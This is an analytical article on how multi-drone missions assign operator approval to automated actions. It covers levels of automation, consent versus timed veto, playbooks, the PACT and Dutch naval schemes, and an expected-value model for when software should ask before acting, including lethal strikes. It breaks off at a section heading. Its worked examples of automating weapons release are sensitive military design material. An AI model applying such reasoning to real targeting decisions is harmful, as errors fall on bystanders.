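# Operator Approval in Multi-Drone Missions: Matching Human Consent to the Risk of the Task

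## One operator supervising several drones

In a multi-drone mission, several unmanned aircraft work together under the direction of one person or a small crew. Software flies the aircraft and does a growing share of the mental work the crew used to do, such as choosing routes, dividing up a search and picking objects out of video. Some of these actions need operator approval, which means a human must permit them before the software carries them out. The people who design and command such missions have to decide which actions need it.

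Suppose one operator has five drones over a wooded valley. Four carry cameras and are looking for a truck-mounted missile launcher. The fifth carries a small bomb and circles a few kilometres back. Within ten minutes, one search drone detours around a rain shower, another runs low on battery and heads home, and a third films a shape under the trees that its software rates as a probable launcher. The software plans a second look from a different angle and an attack run for the armed drone. The operator would probably rather not be told about the detour, but would want to be asked about the attack run, because the shape may be a logging truck with two people in the cab.

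Missions similar to this one already happen. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night attack by three drones using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The operator marks out a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have found the target. One drone then scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others work out exactly when to release their munitions. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, most missions with this software use three drones and some have used eight; without it, each drone would need its own pilot. However, in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast writes that Ukraine's battlefields have not yet seen swarms on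 any meaningful scale. He prefers to describe what current technology does as "single operator, multi-platform".

Elsewhere the usual ratio is still at least one operator to one drone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, notes that US civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported the same baseline for military drones in 2019. To change that, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, DIU (2026), offered up to $100 million in January 2026 for software that turns a commander's plain-language intent into the actions of a whole fleet. The programme had moved forward by November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), though the competition's results were still pending. Rescue services want something similar.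 *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026), which draws on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency crews, describes the ideal as a single operator whose drones handle routine progress on their own and who can step in quickly when risk or uncertainty rises.

### Supervisory control

This way of working is called supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes, while automation does the continuous work. The idea predates these drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator supervises such an arm by ordering it to take a nut off a bolt and watching in case it slips, rather than controlling it directly by guiding every movement with a joystick.

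Draper and van Breda, introducing a NATO research group's report on unmanned vehicles, describe the supervisor's work as overseeing programmed events and managing unexpected changes to the plan. They expected the work to get harder once vehicles could make decisions that were not in the plan, since the operator would then have to judge quickly whether each decision was sensible. The operator supervising the drones over the valley is in that position. The attack run was not in the plan; the software generated it a moment ago, and the operator knows only the reasons shown on the screen.

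### The three loops of a drone

Engineers describe the control of a drone as a set of loops. In each loop, a person or a computer measures the current state, compares it with the desired state, makes a correction and measures again. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007) describe three nested loops of this kind in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

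The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. Aerodynamics constrains this loop, and a bad correction can crash a drone in seconds. The next loop is navigation, which covers following waypoints, arriving on time, and avoiding no-fly zones and air defences. The outermost loop manages the mission and its payload, meaning the cameras or weapons on board. Someone has to monitor the sensor data and decide how to respond. Health monitoring spans all three loops and checks that systems such as the battery, engine and radio link stay within normal limits. The operator attends to it only intermittently, and it is the first task to be neglected when the operator gets busy.

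Automation can now do some of the reasoning in the outermost loop, which Cummings and colleagues thought in 2007 it generally could not. Swarmer's scout drone, for example, identifies the target itself, which is a mission task. The loops are still nested, so if an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. A stalled drone cannot follow its route, and a lost drone will film the wrong area.

This is why one person can run several aircraft only if automation handles the whole inner loop. Hand flying continuously takes most of a person's attention, so an operator who hand flies one drone has little left for that drone's own route and camera. A second drone would have nobody at the controls and would not stay in the air. Navigation needs attention less often. A drone between two waypoints may need nothing for minutes, so the operator can give it a new route and move on to the next drone.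 A breakdown in the order of priority can crash even a single aircraft, and Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military drone, as examples.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state outright that the inner loop must be automated, and they built this into their own simulation of a four-drone strike. Other experiments support the requirement only indirectly. When Cummings and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of one person controlling several vehicles, they found that every research team had automated the inner loop and none had discussed the choice. These studies did not test the alternative, apparently because nobody thought it worth testing. The only resistance came from organisations that still insisted on a human "flying" the aircraft. Cummings and colleagues attributed this to culture,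 since every drone of the time already had the necessary technology.

Flying several aircraft also adds the work of preventing collisions between them and dividing objectives among them. *GURU* argues that a human giving inputs one at a time cannot keep choosing routes, resolving collisions, assigning objectives and repairing radio links for a whole team. In its design, the aircraft handle time-critical estimation, coordination and motion, while the human remains responsible for the mission's intent, constraints, exceptions and authorizations.

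Because software runs the inner loop, even an operator's direct commands pass through it before the drone acts. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) treats a spoken or gestured command as a request, which the software checks against safety constraints. If the operator waves the drone towards a wall, for example, it should not simply fly there.

### Ten levels, and where approval sits

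Between a person doing a task and a machine doing it there are many intermediate arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank put them on a scale of ten steps, each of which is a level of automation. Later researchers have reworded the scale, and in the form now common it comes to this:

| Level | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Decides and acts without help |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Picks one and carries it out |
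| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Picks one and carries it out |
| 4 | Recommends a single option | Follows the advice or ignores it |
| 5 | Recommends an option and carries it out on approval | Approves, or nothing happens |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | Can stop it before the time is up |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
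| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program judges a report necessary | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | None |

At Level 5, consent, the system acts only if the operator approves. At Level 6, veto, it acts unless the operator objects. The research literature calls these management by consent and management by exception. An attentive operator can get the same result from either, but a distracted one may not. Suppose the armed drone is ready to attack a suspected launcher while the operator is busy with another drone whose battery is failing. Under consent, the drone holds its bomb, and the launcher, if it is one, may drive away. Under a veto with a thirty-second countdown, the drone drops the bomb when the time runs out, even if the target is not a launcher.

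Researchers group the levels slightly differently. Cummings and colleagues count levels 4 and 5 as consent, and treat 7 to 10 as one class because the human has no part in the decision at those levels. Cummings and Mitchell count only level 5 as consent. Their definition is cleaner, because at level 4 the machine only advises and the person still has to carry out the action.

The scale combines several different distinctions. The lower levels differ in who works out the options. At level 5 the operator must approve an action before it happens, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the operator is told about the action, and a bomb dropped at level 7 does the same damage as one dropped at level 9. For approval, the important distinction is between level 5, level 6 and anything above 6.

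### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Soldiers, lawyers and journalists seldom use the numbers and instead describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", where the loop is the process of making and carrying out a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave definitions that others often use. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without any human input.

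Consent roughly corresponds to having the operator "in the loop", and veto to having the operator "on the loop". However, levels 1 to 4 are also "in the loop", and an on-the-loop override may come after an action has begun, whereas the level 6 veto comes before it. Human Rights Watch also classes a weapon as fully autonomous when a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to count. By that standard, a countdown too short for anyone to use does not give the operator a veto.

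DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to give up this vocabulary, arguing in *The End of the Loop* that the label depends on how one draws the loop. A driver who steers and sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The pilot's role is similarly hard to classify with a "loyal wingman", an unmanned combat aircraft that takes direction from a pilot in a nearby fighter. A US Air Force secretary described that role as calling plays. This arguably puts the pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has classed a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

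The operator of the three Ukrainian drones ordered the attack and was in the loop for that decision. The drones chose the moment of release, and nothing in Ukrainska Pravda's account suggests that the operator could veto it. An official could therefore reasonably describe the mission as human-in-the-loop while a critic described it as human-out-of-the-loop.

This objection seems right about labels for whole machines, but it has much less force against labels for single actions. "The operator is in the loop for the release of this weapon at this target" is a definite claim that an investigator could check. Naming the action does not answer another of DiNapoli's complaints, that the terms set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. An operator who presses "approve" without looking would still count as being in the loop.

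### Levels belong to tasks

Giving a whole drone one level is misleading in the same way. The armed drone over the valley holds itself steady in the wind at level 10. It might steer around the rain at level 7 and tell the operator afterwards, move to a new holding area at level 6, and release its bomb only at level 5. The average is 7, and a commander who heard that this was a "level 7 drone" would wrongly conclude that it releases its bomb and tells the operator afterwards.

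Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning one level of automation to all the loops at once, so that nobody could tell which piece of automation had helped or hurt the operator. In their own work, they held the two inner loops constant and varied only the outermost. Cummings and colleagues reviewed the older studies and rated each loop separately. They rated one study, of operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, as fully automatic in the motion and navigation loops and as management by consent in the mission loop, meaning that the missiles flew themselves but the system still needed the operator's approval for mission decisions.

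The level of operator approval for the same task can also vary with who the operator believes might be in the area. The Air Current describes two ways of using Swarmer's software to attack targets. The operator can select the targets on a video screen or, if confident that an area holds no friendly forces or civilians, draw a "kill box" on a map and let the drones select targets inside it.

An approval level determines whether a drone takes a given kind of action on its own, takes it unless the operator vetoes it, or waits for consent. Someone has to choose a level for every kind of action in the mission. Requiring consent for everything would put the operator back into all the loops that automation was supposed to take over, while requiring it for nothing would leave the software to deal with the logging truck. A compromise based on the nested loops would leave flight and navigation to the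 machine and the mission to the human, but it would set the wrong level for some actions. It would let a drone change its route without consent, even if the new route crossed a border, and would require consent to turn a camera to the left, which hardly needs it.

Officials tend to reserve ethical decisions for humans. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that machines should do what they can and should do, while humans keep the "key areas" where they must make decisions ethically and morally. In the passage that DiNapoli quotes, he did not say how to identify those areas, which leaves open why some of a drone's tasks should need approval and others should not.

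## Forms of operator approval

One of the four search drones over the valley is assigned to the eastern slope. It films a truck that may be a launcher, driving along a forest road towards the edge of the drone's search area, with a village a few kilometres beyond. The software plans to have the drone follow, which would keep the truck in view but leave the eastern slope unwatched and take the drone over houses. A designer could apply any of several forms of approval to this action, and the choice matters most when the operator does not answer.

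### The life of a request

The software requests approval when it plans an action outside the drone's permission state, which is the set of actions the drone may currently take without new human input. For the truck, the trigger is the edge of the search area. The software could send the request when the drone reaches the edge, or earlier, when it predicts that the truck will cross. An early request gives the operator more time to think, but some will prove unnecessary because the truck stops or turns round. Using a particular aircraft can also trigger a request. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) gives the example of software that may use an infantry company's own drone freely but has to ask before using the battalion's.

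The operator then has to understand what the software is proposing, which can be difficult. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots could have refused what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at spotting the second kind, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

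An operator who reads "follow vehicle" will expect the drone to trail the truck. If the software also plans to descend to 100 metres for a better look at the cab, the request needs to include that, as well as the fact that nobody will be watching the slope. Olson and Sarter attributed the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback and trouble predicting what the automation would do next. Showing operators what is about to change would probably help more than describing the goal more fully.

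The time the operator has to answer depends on the truck's speed and how far the camera can follow it. At 45 km/h the truck covers 750 metres a minute, so if the camera can keep it in view for 1.5 kilometres past the boundary, the operator has two minutes. A "yes" after three minutes would approve a different action, because the drone would now have to search for the truck instead of following it. Letting a request lapse when the facts behind it change therefore makes more sense than keeping every request open for the same fixed time.

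It also has to be clear what counts as an answer. A button marked "approve" leaves little doubt, but a spoken "OK" may only mean that the operator has heard. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008), which deals with controls for a dozen drones guarding an airbase, distinguishes two ways in which such a message can go wrong. In a non-understanding, the software cannot interpret the message and has to ask again, which takes a few seconds. In a misunderstanding, it interprets the message wrongly and could send the drone off on an approval that nobody gave. Having the software read the order back before acting on it would catch some of these misunderstandings.

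Silence has at least four possible causes: the operator read the request and decided against it, the operator never noticed it, the request never reached the screen, or the answer never reached the drone. The drone cannot distinguish between these unless the ground station confirms that the request is on display and the drone confirms that it has received the answer. Without these confirmations, a broken link can turn a refusal into permission. For example, if the operator presses "stop" but a ridge blocks the signal, the countdown runs out and the drone leaves. A designer can prevent this by cancelling the countdown whenever the link drops, which in effect replaces the veto with a requirement for consent until the link returns.

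If an operator answers only "Yes, follow it" to a request to follow a truck, the approval does not specify how far, how long or how low the drone may fly, or what it should do if the truck parks in a village. The drone may also lose the truck under trees and find a similar one two minutes later. The operator approved following the first truck, and only the software's matching connects that approval to the second. If the operator states no limits, the software or its designer in effect sets them.

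### Five forms, one truck

The following table gives the result of silence under each form of approval, first with a working link and then without one.

| Form | The operator does not respond | The radio link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | The drone keeps searching its area | The drone keeps searching its area |
| Consent | The drone keeps searching its area | The drone keeps searching its area |
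| Timed veto | The drone follows the truck when the countdown ends | The drone follows, unless the design cancels the countdown |
| Advance approval | The drone follows, within the limits | The drone follows, and nobody can withdraw the approval |
| Acting, then reporting | The drone is already following | The drone follows, and the report arrives late |

Under direct command, the software proposes nothing. The operator has to see the truck, decide that it matters and order the drone after it. An operator watching four video feeds will miss some trucks, and nothing on the screen will show that they were missed. However, direct command works well when the software cannot observe the reason for an action, such as a phone call from someone in the village reporting a launcher. Designers also use it to keep certain choices with people. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface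 for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, list target designation among the things they frequently required a human to specify, even where planning software might have been able to decide.

With consent, the software finds the truck and requests approval, so the operator only has to judge the request. Consent can fail if the operator answers too late and the truck escapes, or if the operator approves without understanding, as many of the 757 pilots did. The second failure is harder to detect because the log will show a proper approval. Consent is a natural choice when the drone can wait and the operator knows something relevant or can find it out in time. If the operator has only the software's summary, the request mostly adds delay.

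A timed veto spares the operator from having to answer every harmless request. However, countdowns on two drones may overlap, and the operator may spend the entire second countdown dealing with the first.

A veto makes most sense where doing nothing is dangerous. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, proposes it for fighter pilots who have lost their sense of the aircraft's position and motion. If a pilot knew he was disoriented but could not overcome it, the system would announce a recovery manoeuvre and fly it unless he revoked it. If the system had to wait for consent, a pilot too confused to answer might fly into the ground.

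The operator also needs a workable alternative after a veto. Saget and colleagues give the example of an automatic landing that the operator can stop by disconnecting the autopilot and landing the aircraft by hand. This is feasible for an operator with one drone, but an operator with five would have to neglect the other four to do it.

Some systems have no countdown. Miller's list of authority levels includes "override", in which the software may proceed until the supervisor steps in, with or without an agreed waiting period. Without the wait, the drone sets off after the truck at once, so this is a form of acting and then reporting in which the operator can call the drone back. Calling it back would work for the truck, since the drone can turn round, but would be useless for a bomb already in the air. Miller also warns that stepping in may destabilize the system or come too late.

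With advance approval, the operator decides before take-off what the drones may do. For example, the operator might allow one search drone at a time to follow a truck up to five kilometres beyond its area, for at most ten minutes and without crossing the river. The kill boxes in the Ukrainian software are also advance approvals, but with far more at stake. A program on board must then enforce the limits. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a layer of fixed rules that checks each proposed action against human authorization, rules of engagement and geofences, which are boundaries drawn on a map.

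Such a layer can enforce "five kilometres" reliably as long as the drone knows where it is. It enforces "trucks only" less reliably, because that limit depends on the same image recognition whose mistakes the layer was supposed to contain. Circumstances may also change after the operator has agreed. If villagers start to leave along the forest road, drones will pursue families in lorries under a permission that was sensible when the operator gave it. Advance approval works best for frequent, predictable events and for places where the link often fails. Since nobody can withdraw it during an outage, it should carry an expiry time.

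In the last form, the automation acts and then reports. Miller calls this level "inform" but thinks "report" might be the better name, because a supervisor with no power to override loses little by hearing about the action afterwards. If a system gives people no way to inspect individual flight-control commands, Miller notes, the automation must have full authority over those commands or, at most, be required to report them. Reporting would also suit a drone that turns its camera to watch the truck leave. It suits the pursuit less well, because by the time the operator reads the report, the drone may be over the village. A long list of trivial reports makes that delay more likely.

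### Approving a group or a whole plan

When one drone leaves, others have to cover for it. The software might propose that the second drone follows the truck, the first and third widen their search patterns to include the eastern slope, and the fourth climbs to relay radio signals over the ridge. If the operator has to approve each action separately, they make four decisions and can easily break the plan. For example, approving the pursuit but refusing the wider patterns would leave an unintended gap in coverage. A single approval for the whole plan avoids this and takes less time.

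An operator who approves a plan for several drones at once may miss important details. The operator may see four coloured lines on a map and one button, and not notice that the third drone's new pattern runs low over the village. Miller and colleagues describe the same trade-off between speed and detail when a pilot orders an unmanned wingman to reconnoitre an area. The order is very quick to give for such a complex behaviour, but it authorizes any path and any speed. They expected senior commanders with many aircraft to delegate in these broad terms, and junior ones to review even the lowest levels of a plan.

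An operator cannot review every detail of a plan. Miller and colleagues point out that a complete plan would contain entries such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a time given to the hundredth of a second, and would be out of date long before take-off. In their design, a separate program keeps adjusting the plan in flight after the operator has accepted it. The operator is therefore approving a range of behaviour, and the designer has to decide how far the drones can depart from the plan before they need new approval. For example, the original approval still covers a search pattern that shifts fifty metres in the wind, but new approval is needed if one drone turns back with engine trouble and an armed drone takes its place over a village.

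An operator can approve a plan as a whole without approving every part of it. Under Miller's scheme, a sub-task can have a different level of authority from the task above it. In a mission to photograph a target, the software might need approval to launch a drone, choose the route with full authority, only recommend how to take the picture, and report on the final stage. A standing policy can also limit the software's authority. If the rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, "approval" is the most authority the software can have over any task that includes one. The operator could then accept a plan for all five drones with one click, but the armed drone would still need approval before dropping its bomb.

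### Plays

A play is a named, prepared manoeuvre. Miller developed the idea with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and took it from team sports, where a quarterback calls a play and every player already knows the goal and the range of acceptable moves. Miller and colleagues designed their version for a DARPA programme meant to let one person control five or more unmanned combat aircraft.

In their prototype, an operator who wants to put an airfield out of action picks "airfield denial" from a menu. In the software's model of this mission, the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps suppressing air defences before or during the attack. The operator still has to specify the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point, and can mark them on a map. In the general design, the operator can also require or forbid particular tasks and aircraft. The planning software checks whether the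 plan is feasible and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. It then fills in the remaining steps or reports why it cannot.

For the truck, the operator would call "follow vehicle", tap the truck on the screen and set the distance, time and minimum height. This combines two of the forms above, because the operator commands the pursuit directly and, by setting the limits, approves in advance every turn and climb it requires. The call takes seconds because other people worked out the manoeuvre beforehand, when they had time to discuss it.

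The operator depends on the playbook's designers having thought of the right manoeuvres. If the driver stops and walks into the forest carrying something, "follow vehicle" will keep the drone over an empty truck. An operator in a hurry may then call whichever play is closest to what is needed and authorize movements that nobody wanted. Operators therefore benefit from a way to direct the drones without the playbook, and *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface* tested one.

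That 2005 paper reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots playing capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Participants used plays, waypoint-by-waypoint control or both, and the flexible interface improved performance. The game tests speed and coordination reasonably well, but it included no bystanders, so it offers little evidence on whether operators set sensible limits when they call a play.

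### PACT

Someone still has to assign a form of approval to each task, preferably before the mission starts. The British scheme PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) does this through what its designers call contracts. It came out of the Ministry of Defence's "Cognitive Cockpit" project for fast-jet pilots. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, PACT has six levels, and the middle four are named after the army's terms for kinds of support.

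| Level | Name | The computer's part | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |
| 4 | Direct support | Announces an action and takes it unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke |
| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorizes it | Accepts the advice and authorizes the action |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Decides whether to accept the advice, and acts |
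| 1 | At call | Advises only on request | Has full authority |
| 0 | Commanded | None | Has full authority |

Level 3 is consent and level 4 is veto. The scheme has fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's scale, mainly because it does not divide its most automated levels by who is told about the action afterwards.

During mission planning, the pilot gives each task a default level or accepts a preset one. The pilot also agrees which other levels the task may move to and under what conditions. In the air, the pilot can change a level with buttons on the stick and throttle, a touch screen or a spoken command. The system can also change it, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to.

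Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with chaff, the metallic strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. In their example, chaff release is automatic by default. If less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The computer can therefore release chaff freely while there is plenty, and the pilot can have more control over the last of it. The pilot can check the contract to see what would trigger a change.

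A PACT contract differs from advance approval because it can set how the software will ask for permission without deciding the answer. Before take-off, an operator might agree that a drone needs consent to leave its search area, that if another drone has an emergency it may leave unless the operator vetoes the move before a countdown ends, and that the decision may never become automatic. The operator would at least know about the veto rule, but it may still be a bad rule, because the countdown would start just when the operator was least likely to be looking.

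The Cognitive Cockpit team demonstrated its decision support at Farnborough in March 2001. The demonstration showed that the technology was feasible, but not that pilots make better decisions under contracts than under fixed levels.

### The Dutch naval scheme

PACT gives a level to each task. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, also let a task's level vary with the object it concerns. Their setting was a warship's command centre, where the crew deals with many "tracks", each of which is the system's record of one ship or aircraft. For each track, the crew has to identify the type of craft, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, assess the threat, keep watching its behaviour and possibly engage it with weapons.

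The computer does this assessment as well, all the time and for every track, and stores its conclusions separately from the crew's. The levels of automation follow from what the system does with the second set of conclusions. In the account by de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, there are four:

- At ADVICE, the operator can look up the computer's view with a key press or a mouse click.
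- At CONSENT, the computer compares the two views and alerts the operator to any disagreement.
- At VETO, the computer takes responsibility for the task but alerts the operator to its actions, so that the operator can intervene.
- At SYSTEM, the computer takes over the task entirely.

Under the Dutch CONSENT, the computer points out, for example, that the operator has marked a boat as neutral while the computer's own calculation makes it suspect. If the operator ignores the alert, responsibility for the boat's identity stays with the operator. Other researchers use "consent" to mean that the computer proposes an action and waits for permission, so a reader comparing results across the two literatures could easily mistake this warning system for an approval system. The Dutch VETO is closer to the usual meaning of veto, although the description gives no fixed countdown.

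Setting approval levels by object is useful because the same task can call for more human control with some objects than with others. A ferry on its usual route and an unknown speedboat heading for the ship both need identifying, but the crew might let the computer identify the ferry and identify the speedboat themselves. Over the valley, the operator could let the drones follow delivery vans unless the operator vetoes it, but require consent before they follow anything that might be a launcher, since a drone that trails a launcher may reveal the search. A single level for "follow vehicle" would apply the same rule to both.

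One scenario that de Greef and Arciszewski describe had 34 tracks near the ship. With five tasks per track, that makes 170 settings, many more than anyone could adjust by hand during a watch. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) uses "working agreements" to control the levels. Users set the lowest and highest level of automation in advance, and the system adjusts itself between those bounds. The upper bound is meant to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that the crew wants to keep.

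*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports that the scheme had an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent in a realistic simulation with eight naval officers, rising to 65 per cent in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios, with no negative side effects. The group was small. The evaluation also concerned automation that adapted to the officers' workload, so it supports the package as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from setting levels track by track.

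## Matching the approval to the risk of the action

The usual basis for choosing among these forms is risk. The more harm a wrong action could do, the more say the operator should have over it, so a drone might be allowed to fly around a rain shower without asking but have to wait for permission to attack. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes this risk among its criteria for how far to automate a task.

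Their primary criteria are the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its decisions and actions are. The framework is qualitative, so it gives a designer grounds for treating the bomb more cautiously than the detour, but no way to work out how much of the operator's time the extra caution justifies.

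*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a numerical method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares the two using how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, the value of right and wrong decisions, and the probability of a failure. A similar calculation works for approval, where the operator is the detector and the software's bad choices are the failures.

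### When asking pays

Suppose the software has chosen an action and can either take it or ask first. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the choice is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong choice goes ahead.
- *m* is the chance that the operator misses the error when asked.
- *f* is the chance that the operator rejects a correct choice.
- *B* is the benefit of a correct action, which a rejection throws away.
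- *c* is the cost of the operator's attention and of the delay.

If the software acts alone, the expected value is (1 − p)B − pL. If it asks, the operator lets through only a fraction m of the wrong choices but also blocks a fraction f of the correct ones, so the expected value is (1 − p)(1 − f)B − pmL − c. Asking is the better option when

p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fB + c

The left side is the harm the operator prevents, and the right side is the good the operator prevents plus the burden of asking.

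The rule assumes that a wrong proposal does no harm once the operator rejects it. This is reasonable when the proposal is to release a bomb, because rejecting it keeps the bomb on its rack. The assumption fails when a drone is on a collision course and its software proposes turning the wrong way, because rejecting the turn leaves the drone on that course.

Two actions from the search over the valley illustrate the rule. All the numbers are invented. In both cases p = 0.05, m = 0.3 and f = 0.05. A wrong search leg wastes a few minutes of flying, while a wrong engagement kills the two people in the logging truck. Asking has a bigger downside for the engagement because the operator has to study the image and the launcher may get away in the meantime.

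| | Search leg | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong, L | 10 | 10,000 |
| Benefit if right, B | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of asking, c | 2 | 22 |
| Harm prevented, p(1 − m)L | 0.35 | 350 |
| Good prevented plus cost, (1 − p)fB + c | about 2.2 | about 27 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

Nobody can measure L for a dead civilian in the same units as a destroyed launcher, so it helps to know how far the values could move before the answers changed. With the other values fixed, asking the operator to approve the engagement is worthwhile whenever L is above about 760, which is less than eight times the benefit of destroying a launcher. A commander who thinks killing two bystanders is worse than that doesn't need an exact figure. Even with better software, asking remains worthwhile until the software is wrong less than about once in 260 attacks. For the search leg, asking would become worthwhile only if L rose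 to about 64, or if the software were wrong nearly a third of the time.

The answer also depends on B. Suppose the launcher is about to fire at a town, so that stopping it is worth 10,000 instead of 100. The operator's occasional wrong rejections now lose 475 on average, the right side rises to about 497, and the drone should attack without asking. High stakes alone therefore don't justify requiring approval. Approval is worthwhile when wrongly acting is much worse than wrongly holding back, and the argument for automatic defence against incoming missiles is that these two errors are closer to equally bad.

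The rule also leaves out a third option, doing nothing. With the original numbers, an attack has an expected value of −405 without approval and about −82 with it. Approval is a great improvement, but keeping the armed drone away would be better still. Asking for approval would be better than staying away only if the operator missed fewer than about 14 per cent of the software's errors, instead of 30, or if the software made fewer errors.

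Horvitz includes all three options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Based on that probability and the value of each possible outcome, it did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar. Horvitz derives the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. By the same reasoning, an unapproved drone attack has a higher expected value than no attack only if p is below B/(B + L), or about 1 per cent. An approval rule for a weapon should probably include this comparison, since an operator who receives a request may assume that someone has already judged the attack worth making.

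In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) derive the general principle behind these examples, that the optimal level of automation falls as the severity of harm or the probability of failure rises. They write expected loss as the product of three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. Here the second factor is m if the software asks for approval and 1 if it acts alone. The result is theoretical and assumes that more automation lets more failures cause harm, which is true only if people catch some failures at lower levels of automation.

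### Veto against consent

So far the operator has answered every request. Suppose instead that the operator is busy with another drone and fails to look at a fraction s = 40 per cent of announcements before the countdown ends. Under a veto, all the errors that the operator does not look at go ahead, along with a fraction m of the rest. The expected loss from errors is p(s + (1 − s)m)L, or 290 for the engagement. Under consent, the request waits until the operator looks, and the loss is pmL, or 150. With no approval, it would be 500.

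Some requests would lapse because the launcher drives off before the operator gets to them. Consent then prevents even more wrong attacks, since the drone never acts on a lapsed request. If all the neglected requests lapse, the expected loss from errors falls to 90. Consent gives up good attacks worth 38 compared with the veto, but it avoids 200 in losses from wrong ones.

The gap between a veto and a consent request that waits is ps(1 − m)L, which is 140 for the engagement and 0.14 for the search leg. A veto is therefore almost as safe as consent for the search leg, and it saves the operator from having to answer. The case for a veto also depends on s, which varies with the operator's whole workload rather than with the action. A veto that is safe with two drones may therefore be unsafe with eight, even if the action and the software are the same.

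### When the approval step fails

Suppose now that m is 0.99 for the engagement. After approving so many correct attack runs, the operator checks only as a formality and misses 99 out of 100 errors. The harm prevented falls from 350 to 5, well below the 27 lost by asking, so under the rule the software should stop asking.

The expected loss from errors is 495 with this approval step and 500 without it. Neither figure is acceptable if an expected loss of 150 was the reason for allowing the attacks. The small difference does not show that the drone can safely attack alone, because the software is no better than before. The sensible responses are to repair the approval step or stop the attacks, but the rule as written includes neither.

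Asking for approval is worthwhile as long as the operator catches at least about one error in nineteen. An approval step could meet this very low bar and still let through far more wrong attacks than anyone intended, so a designer should set a required value of m rather than only check that asking is worthwhile.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes two rules that guard against this mistake. The first is to credit a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failures. For an operator, this would mean including deliberately wrong proposals in exercises and counting how many the operator stops. An approval log cannot provide this count because careless and careful approvals look the same in it. The second is to classify an action by its inherent consequence, and not to lower the class because a control exists. A weapons release would stay in the highest class even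 if a human always approved it. Nobody has yet tested the method empirically, but both rules follow fairly directly from the arithmetic.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives similar advice from control theory. It derives a threshold for how inclined a person must be to intervene before the benefits of overriding an autonomous system outweigh the drawbacks of switching. When people fall below that threshold, it recommends alerting them or making it easier to take over.

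### Undoing an action and waiting for an answer

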